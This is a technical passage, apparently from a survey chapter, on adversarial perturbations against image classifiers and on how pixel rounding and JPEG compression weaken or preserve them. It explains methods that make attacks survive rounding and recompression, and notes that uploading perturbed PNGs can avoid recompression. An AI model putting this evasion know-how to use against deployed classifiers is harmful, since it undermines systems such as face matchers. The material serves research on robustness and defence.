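The simplest solution is to keep every pixel value a whole number throughout the attack. The fast gradient sign method does this if ε is a whole number of grey levels. Bu and colleagues ran it on handwritten digits with a default ε of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 76.5 grey levels, and rounding lowered its success rate from 98.61% to 98.58%. When they set ε to 76 grey levels, rounding made no difference.

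The drawback of a sign step is that it changes almost every pixel value by at least one grey level, so the root-mean-square distortion is about 1 even if the decision boundary is only 0.2 grey levels away. An attacker can reduce this distortion by changing only the most influential pixels, as Chen and colleagues did against support-vector detectors.

Tondi studied the same problem for neural networks that detect image manipulation. Existing attacks on these detectors produced perturbations so small that rounding tended to cancel them. Tondi's attack instead minimises distortion among whole-number images, and it caused the detectors to make wrong decisions with very small distortions.

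### Repairing a rounded image

Carlini and Wagner run their attack on real numbers, then round every pixel value to the nearest whole number. If the attack no longer works after rounding, they use a greedy search, which changes one value at a time, choosing the best available change at each step, until the attack works again. They report that this search never failed, and they count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

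This seems to conflict with the result that rounding cut the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate from 100% to 10%, probably because the program used for that result did not include the repair. Bu and colleagues obtained a version with greedy search from Carlini and tested it on handwritten digits. It greatly reduced the losses from rounding without increasing distortion.

Changing one value at a time can be slow. In the earlier example, where every derivative has a size of 0.0001 per grey level, rounding raised the score by 5.4. Undoing that increase would take 54,000 changes of one grey level. Attacks on real networks need fewer changes because some pixels affect the score much more than others, but the search still has to compute gradients frequently.

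### Rounding during the attack

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) can round the image at the end of every step, so later steps can correct the damage. Because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, the attack computes the gradient at the rounded image and takes the next step as if rounding had a derivative of 1. This method is called a straight-through estimator. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) applies it to the rounding inside JPEG compression.

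Rounding at every step causes two new problems. If a step moves every pixel value by less than half a grey level, rounding undoes the whole step and the attack wastes a gradient computation. Rounding also changes the perturbation's length, which interferes with DDN's adjustment of exactly 5% per step.

Boundary projection, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, corrects for both. It takes steps of increasing size until the image crosses the decision boundary, which takes about 3 of 20 steps on ImageNet photographs. It then repeatedly sets a target length for the perturbation. While the image fools the network, the target is shorter than the current length, by roughly a quarter at first and by very little at the end. The attack moves at right angles to the gradient, searching for a multiple of the step that will give the perturbation the target length after rounding. If the image falls back across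 the boundary, the attack steps against the gradient and lengthens any step so short that rounding would erase it.

The table shows how much these corrections change the mean distortion of boundary projection on ImageNet, converted to root-mean-square grey levels. All versions fooled the network on every image.

| When the attack rounds | 20 gradients | 100 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 0.71 | 0.70 |
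| After every step | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| After every step, with corrected lengths | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Most of the improvement comes from rounding often. Extra gradients barely help the version that rounds only at the end, because they are all computed before rounding and so don't reflect its effect.

An attack with few steps has less opportunity to recover from rounding. With 20 gradient computations and real-valued pixels, DDN fooled the network on 95% of the photographs within a distortion of 0.49 grey levels. With whole-number pixels, its success rate fell to 5%, while boundary projection's fell only from 100% to 96%. With 100 gradient computations, as in the earlier comparison, both success rates fell very little.

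DDN is sometimes a better choice than boundary projection. On CIFAR-10 with 100 gradients, the whole-number requirement raised boundary projection's mean distortion from 0.83 to 1.38 grey levels, but raised DDN's only from 0.92 to 0.97. On handwritten digits, where perturbations are more than 12 grey levels, the requirement made almost no difference to either attack.

### Rounding in the direction of the gradient

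An attacker can also keep the original attack and change only the final rounding. DMS, the method by Zhu and colleagues, computes one more gradient at the attacked image and uses it to round each pixel value in the direction that helps the attack. A value of 120.2 can therefore become 121, even though 120 is closer.

If the image still fails to fool the network, DMS adds one grey level to the 20% of values where this seems most useful, then subtracts one from a second selection of 20%. To choose these values, it averages the gradient along a path from the image to a copy in which every value is one grey level higher or lower. This average predicts the effect of a full grey-level step better than the gradient at a single point does. Lorch and colleagues also found that a derivative poorly predicted the effect of a whole step on support-vector detectors.

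The table gives success rates for the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet after five ways of producing whole numbers.

| Network | Nearest | Always down | Always up | Gradient direction | Full DMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 24.6% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| VGG16 | 33.7% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Always rounding down or always rounding up works much better than rounding to the nearest whole number, which is consistent with the earlier truncation example. Using the gradient adds another 14 to 19 percentage points. The benefit is smaller for attacks with larger perturbations. PGD on Inception v3 still succeeded 96% of the time after ordinary rounding, and DMS raised this to 100%.

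A similar approach works outside images. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) found that rounding yes-or-no features in order of priority preserved attacks better than fixed or random rounding.

Following only the gradient's direction ignores distortion, so a pixel with a tiny influence on the network moves by a full grey level just as readily as an important one. Bonnet and colleagues had tested this rule four years earlier, as an extreme case of a more general method. When they applied it to faint sign-method perturbations, the distortion rose to around 0.7 grey levels, about the same as moving half of the values by one level.

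### Weighing distortion against effect

The general method of Bonnet and colleagues gives distortion and effect a common currency. Let u be the attack's real-valued perturbation and q the change that rounding makes to it, so that the final perturbation is e = u + q. They define a loss L(q) as the network's probability for the true class minus its probability for the wrong class that the attack was aiming at. The attack works when L(q) is negative. They then look for the rounding that minimises

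‖u + q‖² + λL(q),

where λ ≥ 0 sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a given reduction in the loss.

The loss depends on all the pixels together, so this still has 2ⁿ possible solutions. Bonnet and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a linear function around the attacked image:

L(q) ≈ L(0) + g₁q₁ + … + gₙqₙ.

Here gⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value j, not the classifier's score g(x). The constant L(0) does not affect the choice, and everything else is now a sum with one term per pixel value:

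(u + q)² + λgq, dropping the index j.

The attacker can minimise each term separately, which replaces one problem with 2ⁿ solutions by n problems with two solutions each.

If u is not already a whole number, rounding up makes the final change ⌈u⌉ and rounding down makes it ⌈u⌉ − 1. The two costs are

up: ⌈u⌉² + λg(⌈u⌉ − u)

down: (⌈u⌉ − 1)² + λg(⌈u⌉ − 1 − u).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2⌈u⌉ − 1 + λg. Rounding up is at least as good when this difference is zero or negative, so the rule is:

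round up if 1 − 2⌈u⌉ ≥ λg, and down otherwise.

For a pixel with u = 0.3 and g = −0.02, raising the value lowers the loss, so rounding up helps the attack. Since ⌈u⌉ = 1, the condition for rounding up is −1 ≥ −0.02λ, which holds when λ is at least 50. The objective is 1 − 0.014λ for rounding up and 0.006λ for rounding down, and both equal 0.3 at λ = 50. The pixel therefore returns to its original level when λ is below 50 and moves by a full grey level otherwise.

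| u | g | Final change at λ = 0 | What happens as λ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.02 | 0 | Becomes 1 at λ = 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.02 | 0 | Becomes −1 just above λ = 50 |
| 2.4 | −0.02 | 2 | Becomes 3 at λ = 250 |

In the second row, rounding down reduces both the distortion and the loss, so there is no trade-off between them. The last pixel needs a larger λ because going from 2 to 3 raises the squared distortion by 5, while going from 0 to 1 raises it by only 1.

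At λ = 0, every value rounds towards the original image, which erases any change smaller than a full grey level and so is more destructive than ordinary rounding. As λ grows without limit, only the sign of g matters, and the rule becomes the gradient-direction rounding that DMS later used.

### Finding the smallest sufficient λ

A larger λ makes the attack more likely to survive but costs more distortion, so the attacker wants the smallest λ that works. Each pixel value with a conflict between the two aims switches at

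r = (1 − 2⌈u⌉)/g.

This ratio is the extra squared distortion divided by the expected reduction in the loss. In the first row of the table, it is 1/0.02 = 50. Values with the lowest ratios switch first because they are expected to reduce the loss most for the distortion they add.

Bonnet and colleagues sort the ratios and run a binary search. They set λ to the middle ratio, round the image accordingly and run it through the network. If the image fools the network, they continue with the lower half of the ratios, and otherwise with the upper half. Eighteen halvings are enough to search 262,144 ratios, and they never needed more than 18 forward passes in their tests. The search and the gradient together take about as much computation as 20 forward passes, or ten steps of an ordinary attack.

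The search uses the real network because the linear approximation is often poor on ordinary networks. Bonnet and colleagues compared the approximate and true losses as λ increased, and the two often differed considerably on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. One likely reason is that rounding can move the image further than the attack did, beyond the region where the gradient still describes the network. A typical perturbation on these networks is a few tenths of a grey level, while choosing between ⌊u⌋ and ⌈u⌉ changes a pixel by a full level. The approximation was much better on a network trained to resist attacks, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its smaller gradients.

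They also considered running the search on the approximate loss and requiring a safety margin. That would avoid the forward passes, but the right margin is hard to choose. Using the approximation only to order the pixels is safer, because a bad ordering adds unnecessary distortion but cannot make a failed attack look successful. The search can still miss the smallest λ, because the true loss may not fall steadily as λ grows.

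### Results on ordinary networks

Bonnet and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-18, all four attacks that ordinary rounding had defeated now came close to their real-valued success rates or exceeded them:

- The fast gradient sign method improved. At a distortion of 0.4 grey levels, its success rate was ten percentage points higher than without any rounding.
- The other three attacks became slightly worse than their real-valued versions. They kept the same order, with Carlini–Wagner and PGD ahead of the iterated sign method, but the differences between them were tiny.

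Rounding can improve the sign method because the quantiser computes a second gradient. The sign method alone changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that matter little to the attack. The quantiser returns many of these to their original values and concentrates the distortion in the others. The effect was larger on ResNet-50, where the sign method alone needed a distortion of more than 1 grey level to reach a 90% success rate. With the quantiser, it passed 90% at 0.5 grey levels.

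In tests with the sign method and PGD on the two ordinary networks, the quantiser added extra distortion to only 3.7% to 4.8% of the pixel values in order to reduce the loss.

With the new rounding, ResNet-50 misclassified the four photographs it had classified correctly after ordinary rounding. It mistook the street sign for a doormat, the baseball for a golf ball, the zebra for a spiral and the school bus for a trolley. The distortions rose from 0.23–0.33 grey levels to 0.32–0.51 but remained imperceptible.

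Better rounding also changes which attack looks best. Zhang and colleagues found that DDN far outperformed PGD and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet, but DDN rounded during the attack while the others rounded only at the end. Bonnet and colleagues applied their own quantiser to the other attacks and allowed each attack 100 gradients. On ResNet-50, DDN did worse than PGD, Carlini–Wagner and even the iterated sign method. The two studies used different networks and settings, but much of DDN's earlier lead probably came from how the other attacks' results were rounded.

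Bonnet and colleagues then built their quantiser into DDN. At each step, they chose λ so that the rounded perturbation had the length DDN scheduled. The search for λ depends only on distortion, so it needs no forward passes. The combined attack did better than both DDN with ordinary rounding at every step and real-valued DDN with the quantiser applied once at the end.

### Searching without the gradient

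The gradient-guided methods need access to the network's internals. An attacker who can only submit images and read the resulting probabilities can still search directly among whole-number images.

Bu and colleagues start with random whole-number perturbations within a fixed limit and rank them by how close they come to fooling the classifier. They pick one of the best, choose some of its pixel values at random and narrow the permitted range for each, away from values common among the worse perturbations. They draw new values from these ranges, test the new images and repeat. In one example, with a limit of 20 grey levels, the search made the classifier label a flamingo as a "hook" after 388 rounds of three new images each. In tests on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on close to 100% of images, a rate comparable to that of attacks that use the gradient.

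*GreedyPixel* (2025) considers only the largest permitted change, up or down, to each colour channel. Even without this restriction, 70% of the changes made by AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, were at the limit. Each colour pixel then has only 2³ = 8 options, but the whole image still has exponentially many, so the method goes through the pixels one at a time. Trying all eight options at every pixel of a 299 by 299 image would take more than 700,000 queries. To save queries, the attacker uses a substitute network to decide which pixels to try first.

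### What whole numbers cost the attacker

Planning for rounding adds little distortion to an attack in absolute terms. The whole-number requirement raised boundary projection's mean distortion on ImageNet from 0.08 to 0.14 grey levels. The relative increase is large, but a distortion of 0.14 amounts to changing about one pixel value in 50 by a single grey level. The PSNR falls from about 70 dB to 65 dB, and both are far above the 48 dB that results from changing every value by one.

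The increase in distortion looks larger if distortion means the largest change to any pixel. A whole-number perturbation must change some pixel value by at least 1, so an attack that needs only 0.2 in real numbers becomes five times as large. It is still very hard to see. Carlini and Wagner caused Inception v3 to misclassify photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, which changes the value by at most one grey level.

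Whether rounding defeats a small perturbation therefore depends on how the attacker rounds. The attacker must deliver a file, which usually holds whole numbers, but only some attacks lose most of their changes to rounding or stop with no margin. An attacker can fix both problems by adding a better rounding step to an existing program. If ordinary rounding restores the correct decision in a test, that perturbation was fragile, but the same photograph may have a nearby whole-number perturbation that works. The repaired image must still reach the classifier with exactly the pixel values the attacker chose, as it would in a PNG file that nobody resaves.

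## What JPEG compression does to a perturbation

PNG keeps the attacker's pixel values exactly, but JPEG does not. JPEG compression represents an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each one, rounding fine detail more heavily than broad patterns. A perturbation of one grey level per pixel can therefore vanish, survive or grow, depending on which pixels it brightens and which it darkens.

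### How JPEG stores an image

CCITT (1992), an international committee for telecommunications standards, published the JPEG standard. It defines the transform and the rounding but leaves the treatment of colour to the software. A colour photograph usually goes through five steps:

1. **Colour conversion.** The software replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one brightness value, called luminance, and two colour values, called chrominance. Luminance is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The chrominance values record how far blue and red depart from it.
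2. **Chroma subsampling.** Because people see fine colour detail poorly, the software usually halves the width and height of the chrominance arrays, for example by averaging squares of 2 by 2 values. In an example from Gibson, Berger and colleagues, in *Digital Compression for Multimedia*, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels keeps all its luminance values but only 256 by 256 values of each chrominance type.
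3. **Cosine transform.** The software subtracts 128 from every value, divides each array into blocks of 8 by 8 and converts each block into 64 coefficients, one per wave pattern.
4. **Quantisation.** It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The file stores these whole numbers in a compact code that loses nothing further.
5. **Reconstruction.** To show the picture, the software multiplies each stored number by its step size, reverses the transform, adds 128 and limits the results to between 0 and 255. It then enlarges the chrominance arrays and converts the colours back.

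The coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ s(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16),

where s(x, y) is the shifted value in column x and row y, the sum runs over all 64 positions, and u, v, x and y run from 0 to 7. C(0) is 1/√2 and the other C values are 1. S(0, 0) is eight times the block's average, S(1, 0) measures the slowest variation from left to right, and S(7, 7) measures a fine checkerboard.

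The transform is linear, so the coefficients of an attacked block are those of the original block plus those of the perturbation. It also preserves length, so the squares of the 64 coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the 64 values. If no value changes by more than ε grey levels, the perturbation of a block has length at most √64 × ε = 8ε, so no coefficient can change by more than 8ε.

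CCITT gives an example table of step sizes for luminance, derived from experiments on what people notice:

| | u = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
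| 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

Most programs offer a quality setting from 1 to 100 that scales this table. In the most widely used software, quality 50 leaves the table unchanged, quality 75 roughly halves the steps, quality 25 doubles them, and quality 100 sets them all to 1.

JPEG compression weakens colour perturbations the most. Suppose an attack raises a pixel's red and blue values by one grey level and lowers its green value by one. Luminance changes by only −0.17, while the two chrominance values change by 0.66 and 0.84. Averaging chrominance over 2 by 2 squares cancels these changes completely if their signs alternate between neighbouring pixels, and halves their typical size if their signs are random. The example chrominance table then applies steps that start at 17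 and are 99 for all patterns except 13 of the broader ones.

### When a change disappears

Take a coefficient S with step size Q. A perturbation that changes it by d disappears if

round((S + d)/Q) = round(S/Q),

which means that the change leaves the coefficient in the same rounding interval. If S is already a multiple of Q, it sits in the middle of its interval, and any change smaller than Q/2 disappears. Whole-number pixel values have the same relation to ordinary rounding. A photograph that someone has already saved as a JPEG with the same table starts very close to this grid, as long as nobody has resized or cropped it since.

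A uniform luminance block with every value at 128 lies on the grid, because all 64 of its coefficients are zero. Suppose the attacker raises or lowers every value by one grey level and then saves the image at quality 50. The squared coefficients of the perturbation add up to 64, but how that total is divided among them depends on the arrangement of the signs.

If the signs are random, the perturbation spreads over all 64 coefficients and changes each by about 1. The smallest step in the quantization table is 10, so a change must exceed 5 to survive rounding. Almost no random pattern changes any coefficient that much, so the block almost always comes back uniformly grey.

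If the signs match the lowest horizontal frequency, the left half of the block rises by one grey level and the right half falls by one. S(1, 0) then changes by 7.25, which exceeds its half-step of 5.5, so the change rounds to one full step of 11. Three other coefficients change by 2.5, 1.7 and 1.4, all well below their half-steps, and these changes round to zero. After reconstruction and rounding, the changes across each row are 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −2 grey levels. Compression has increased the root-mean-square distortion from 1 to 1.5.

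Signs that match the highest frequency form a checkerboard. S(7, 7) changes by 6.57, almost as much as S(1, 0) did, but its half-step is 49.5. Rounding erases that change and the smaller ones in the other coefficients.

The same block at other quality settings gives the following results.

| Quality | Step for S(1, 0) | Change of 7.25 becomes | Step for S(7, 7) | Change of 6.57 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
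| 100 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| 75 | 6 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 11 | 11 | 99 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 0 | 198 | 0 |

As compression gets stronger, the change made by the broad pattern stays at roughly its original size or larger. It disappears all at once when the quantization step exceeds twice the original change.

### Coefficients near the edge of an interval

The coefficients of a photograph that has never been a JPEG, or that someone has since resized, can lie anywhere in their intervals. Suppose S(1, 0) is 5.4, just below the edge at 5.5. Without an attack it rounds to 0. A change of 0.2 moves it to 5.6, which rounds up to a full step of 11, so compression enlarges the change 55 times. A change of −5 has no effect, because it moves the coefficient to 0.4, which also rounds to 0.

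As with coarse rounding of pixel values, the perturbation keeps its average effect if the coefficients are spread evenly over their intervals. For S(1, 0), a change of 1 becomes a change of 11 in one block out of 11 and disappears in the others.

This applies only where coefficients vary by more than a step, mostly in the broad patterns. The coefficients for fine detail are usually small. If one typically lies between −10 and 10 and its step is 99, a change of 6.57 leaves it far from the rounding threshold at 49.5. JPEG therefore reliably erases a perturbation's fine detail in most photographs, but its effect on the broad patterns depends on each coefficient's original value.

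Liu, Liu and colleagues used this difference to design a defence in *Feature Distillation* (2018). Their one-pass version quantises an incoming image again, with their own step sizes, before the network classifies it. A small change can still move a coefficient near a rounding boundary by a full step, so their two-pass version also applies the same step sizes when the camera first saves the picture, before any attack. The coefficients are then already on the grid when the attack begins. Since no coefficient can change by more than 8ε, any step larger than 16ε erases the whole perturbation.

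For the fast gradient sign method, this rule gives a step of 20.5 when ε is about 1.3 grey levels and 61 when ε is 3.8 grey levels. Liu and colleagues tested five attack strengths in this range, and the network classified all the attacked images correctly at about the predicted steps.

They then compared the two versions on MobileNet, a compact network for photographs, using six attacks computed without regard to the defence. Each attack started from 100 photographs that the network had classified correctly. The rounding steps were 20 for the 15 patterns that vary most in normal photographs and 30 for the rest.

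| Processing | Average accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary JPEG, quality 90 | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| One pass | 56% | 68.5% |
| Two passes | 91% | 68.5% |

Both versions use the same steps, so the difference of 35 percentage points comes from starting on the grid. The defender gets this benefit only by controlling how the picture was first saved. An attacker who supplies their own photograph can start from an image that isn't on that grid.

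The two-pass version helped least against a form of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes few pixels by large amounts. Changing a single pixel by 100 grey levels can shift a coefficient by about 24, which is more than half of a 30-unit step.

### How much accuracy compression restores

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) ran one of the first systematic tests in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They attacked the ImageNet validation photographs with the fast gradient sign method, saved the results as JPEGs at quality 75 and classified them with OverFeat, an early network for photographs. Without an attack, the network classified 58% of the photographs correctly.

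| Largest change | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 grey levels | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 grey levels | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The benefit of compression depends on where JPEG makes its changes. To test whether any noise would disrupt the perturbation as well, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that JPEG made to each image attacked at 1 grey level, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image instead. This noise had the same size and distribution of values as the real compression error, but accuracy fell from 23% to 7%.

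They suspected that adversarial perturbations lie mostly outside the set of images that JPEG can produce, so that compression moves an attacked image back into that set. They could not confirm this, and suggested examining the cosine transform of the perturbations. Liu and colleagues later did so for the fast gradient sign method and found the perturbation spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies. Ordinary JPEG is poorly suited to removing such a perturbation, because its small quantization steps preserve the low-frequency part while its large steps remove fine detail that the network also uses. On MobileNet, the fast gradient sign method still succeeded on 62% of images after compression at quality 50.

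In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) varied the JPEG quality setting on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. Lowering the quality at first made both the sign method and DeepFool less successful, but at very low settings the attacks succeeded more often again. They attribute this reversal to the damage that compression itself does. The reversal was stronger on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels and so contain only 16 luminance blocks.

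DeepFool's success on CIFAR-10 fell most steeply at quality 100, where every quantisation step is 1 and quantisation does very little. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool works mainly by changing colour, which chroma subsampling averages at every quality setting. They also note that DeepFool's perturbations are minimal to begin with. Saving the file also rounds pixel values to whole numbers, and the experiment did not separate the effect of this rounding from that of JPEG compression.

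The paper's best-known results combine compression with retraining and voting. Das and colleagues retrained the network separately at each of nine JPEG quality levels, then had each retrained network classify nine compressed versions of the picture. Combining the 81 votes raised accuracy under DeepFool from 27.4% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 91.7% on traffic signs. Some of this gain came from retraining itself, because the attacks targeted the original network and transferred imperfectly to the retrained ones.

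### Removing a large perturbation takes a large change

JPEG2000, a later format, replaces JPEG's cosine transform of separate blocks with a wavelet transform, which repeatedly splits the whole image into a coarser version and the detail missing from that version. This avoids the block edges visible in heavily compressed JPEG images. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) compared the two formats on 1,000 ImageNet photographs classified by Inception v3. They adjusted the compression until the compressed image had a chosen PSNR relative to the attacked image.

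To remove a perturbation of ε grey levels per value completely, compression has to move every value back by ε. The PSNR between the compressed and attacked images then cannot be higher than 20 log₁₀(255/ε). The table lists this limit beside the accuracy that Aydemir and colleagues measured with JPEG.

| Attack | PSNR limit for complete removal | No JPEG | 31 dB | 28 dB | 25 dB | 23 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
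| Sign method, 5 grey levels | 34.2 dB | 22.1% | 36.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% | 37.9% |
| Sign method, 10 grey levels | 28.1 dB | 24.4% | 26.0% | 31.9% | 45.7% | 41.5% |
| Iterated sign method, up to 15 | 24.6 dB or higher | 1.6% | 3.1% | 22.9% | 45.2% | 39.3% |
| Sign method, 20 grey levels | 22.1 dB | 26.6% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 31.7% | 36.1% |

At 31 dB, compression changed the attacked image too little to undo perturbations larger than 5 grey levels, so it barely helped against them. Accuracy rose as the compression error approached the size of the perturbation. With stronger compression, accuracy fell again for all but the largest perturbation, because compression began to damage the picture itself.

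JPEG2000 gave higher accuracy than JPEG in nine of the 16 combinations of attack and PSNR, lower accuracy in six, and the same in one. The format seems to matter less than the amount of compression. When Aydemir and colleagues instead made the files as small as their tools allowed, JPEG2000 restored accuracy under the iterated attack to 51.1%, compared with 22.9% for JPEG. But the JPEG2000 files were about 5 kilobytes and the JPEG files were 9 to 11.5, so the amount of compression differed as well as the format. The researchers don't report accuracy for normal images after compression.

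### Faces in one kilobyte

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (Hurtik and Sochor, 2026) tests much stronger compression, for photographs that must fit into a barcode on an identity document. Hurtik and Sochor compressed face pictures to at most 1,024 or 512 bytes with several codecs (methods for compressing and reconstructing images). A face matcher then turned each picture into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical.

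Hurtik and Sochor measured how much of a gap remained between clean and attacked pictures after both had gone through the same codec. The attackers in this study had no access to the matcher and could not even submit pictures to it. One attack replaced fine detail with crafted high-frequency noise. It changed no pixel by more than 15 grey levels, but lowered the average similarity between the attacked picture and its original from 1 to 0.632, a gap of 0.368.

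The table compares this gap with the damage to clean pictures, measured by the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where a matcher accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. Guessing gives 50%. The gap is an average over four matchers, while the error rate is for one of them.

| Codec | Gap at 1,024 bytes | Error rate, clean, 1,024 bytes | Gap at 512 bytes | Error rate, clean, 512 bytes |
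|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 | 0.069 | 3.23% | 0.005 | 19.5% |
| JPEG | 0.261 | 0.25% | 0.056 | 33.4% |
| Hurtik and Sochor's learned codec | 0.333 | 0.14% | 0.350 | 0.22% |

At 512 bytes, JPEG seems to remove most of the attack, but it also makes clean pictures nearly useless for recognition. The gap between the clean and attacked pictures can be small just because neither resembles the original any more. The learned codec, a neural network trained to preserve identity, keeps faces recognisable but also preserves almost the whole attack. Hurtik and Sochor think it probably reconstructs the fine detail that older codecs discard, including the detail the attacker added.

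Compression removed proportionally more of an attack computed on CLIP, a general-purpose image network, than of the high-frequency attack. Hurtik and Sochor had expected the opposite. JPEG at 1,024 bytes left 41% of the original gap for the CLIP attack, whose changes are spread more widely across frequencies, and 71% for the high-frequency attack. One possible reason is that the high-frequency attack also deletes genuine detail, which no codec can restore. Hurtik and Sochor did not test attackers who account for the codec when computing their perturbations.

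### The cost to normal images

Compression also harms ordinary classification of clean images, as it does with clean faces. The table gives accuracies on unattacked ImageNet photographs. The Inception v3 results come from Liu and colleagues, and those for the other networks come from *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026). ViT-L/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

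| Network | JPEG quality | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 75 | 78% | 74% |
| Inception v3 | 20 | 78% | 68% |
| Inception v3 | 10 | 78% | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | 25 | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 80.1% | 66.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 25 | 78.8% | 68.7% |

A defender who compresses every incoming picture accepts this loss of accuracy on all of them, although few may be attacks. Part of the loss occurs because the networks learned from less compressed images. When Das and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network on compressed pictures, the retrained network generally classified them better than the original did, especially at low quality. Liu and colleagues kept the loss to one percentage point on MobileNet by using smaller rounding steps for the patterns that vary most in normal photographs.

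### Attacks applied after compression

Evans and colleagues argue that compression can make a classifier easier to attack. In their setting, the software compresses the image first, and the attacker then perturbs the decoded pixels and passes them directly to the network. On ImageNet, the sign method reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.5% on original images and to 1.5% on compressed ones. They attribute the difference to compression shrinking the region around each image in which the network gives the right answer.

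They state that the perturbation budgets were identical, but their list of default settings gives different ones.

| Attack | Original images | Compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| Sign method | 2.55 grey levels | 5.1 grey levels |
| PGD | 2 grey levels, 5 steps | 5.1 grey levels, 10 steps |

If the ImageNet tests used these defaults, the attacks on compressed images had at least twice the budget of those on original images. Also, the sign method on original images has a reported PSNR of 14.5 dB (a root-mean-square change of 48 grey levels), but a budget of 2.55 grey levels cannot produce a PSNR below 40 dB. For these reasons, the large difference on ImageNet is weak evidence.

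A separate test on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs in 100 classes, used nominally equal budgets. It gives these accuracies for ResNet-18 under the sign method:

| Budget | Original images | Compressed images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 grey levels | 42.10% | 38.20% | 3.90 points |
| 10.2 grey levels | 22.80% | 19.50% | 3.30 points |
| 15.3 grey levels | 10.03% | 8.46% | 1.57 points |
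| 20.4 grey levels | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.70 points |

Evans and colleagues write that the difference grows with the budget. It grows as a share of the remaining accuracy, from 9% to 16%, but shrinks in percentage points. Elsewhere they compare the 8.46% with an accuracy of 23.4% on original images, supposedly at a budget of 7.65 grey levels, but a table gives 10.03% for that budget. The difference there is about 15 points if the 23.4% is right, and less than 2 if the table is right.

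Their results for networks trained to resist attacks are more persuasive. At a stated budget of 8 grey levels, six such networks were 7 to 9 points less accurate under the sign method when the images had been compressed first, and 4 to 8 points less accurate under PGD. But the comparison omits the networks' accuracy on compressed images without an attack. Compression alone lowers accuracy, so some or all of the difference could come from images that the network would have misclassified without an attack, or that compression had already moved closer to the decision boundary.

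In their theoretical argument, Evans and colleagues limit how fast the network's output can change and conclude that the safe distance around a compressed image is at most a certain value. Such a limit actually shows that the safe distance is at least that value. They also measured the region of correct answers on 100 images and found that it shrank as quality fell. However, in that test they compressed each neighbouring image, while their attacks add a perturbation and do not compress the result.

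JPEG compression cannot remove a perturbation added afterward, so even if attacks on already compressed images are somewhat stronger, that would not contradict the evidence that JPEG removes small perturbations. When Evans and colleagues instead compressed CIFAR-100 images after attacking them, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.9%.

The setting is still realistic. An attacker can download a JPEG photograph, perturb the decoded pixels and upload the result as a PNG file. The perturbation stays intact if the platform classifies that file directly. If the platform first compresses it as a JPEG again with the same step sizes and block positions, the photograph's coefficients start near the middle of their rounding intervals, where a perturbation designed without regard to compression is easiest to erase.

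## Attacks designed to survive compression

In most of the compression tests above, the attacker computed the perturbation without accounting for compression. An adaptive attack includes the compression in the calculation. Attackers need this when they upload a picture to a platform that recompresses it. Evans and colleagues point out that they don't need it if they can perturb the pixels after the last compression.

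### What compression can guarantee

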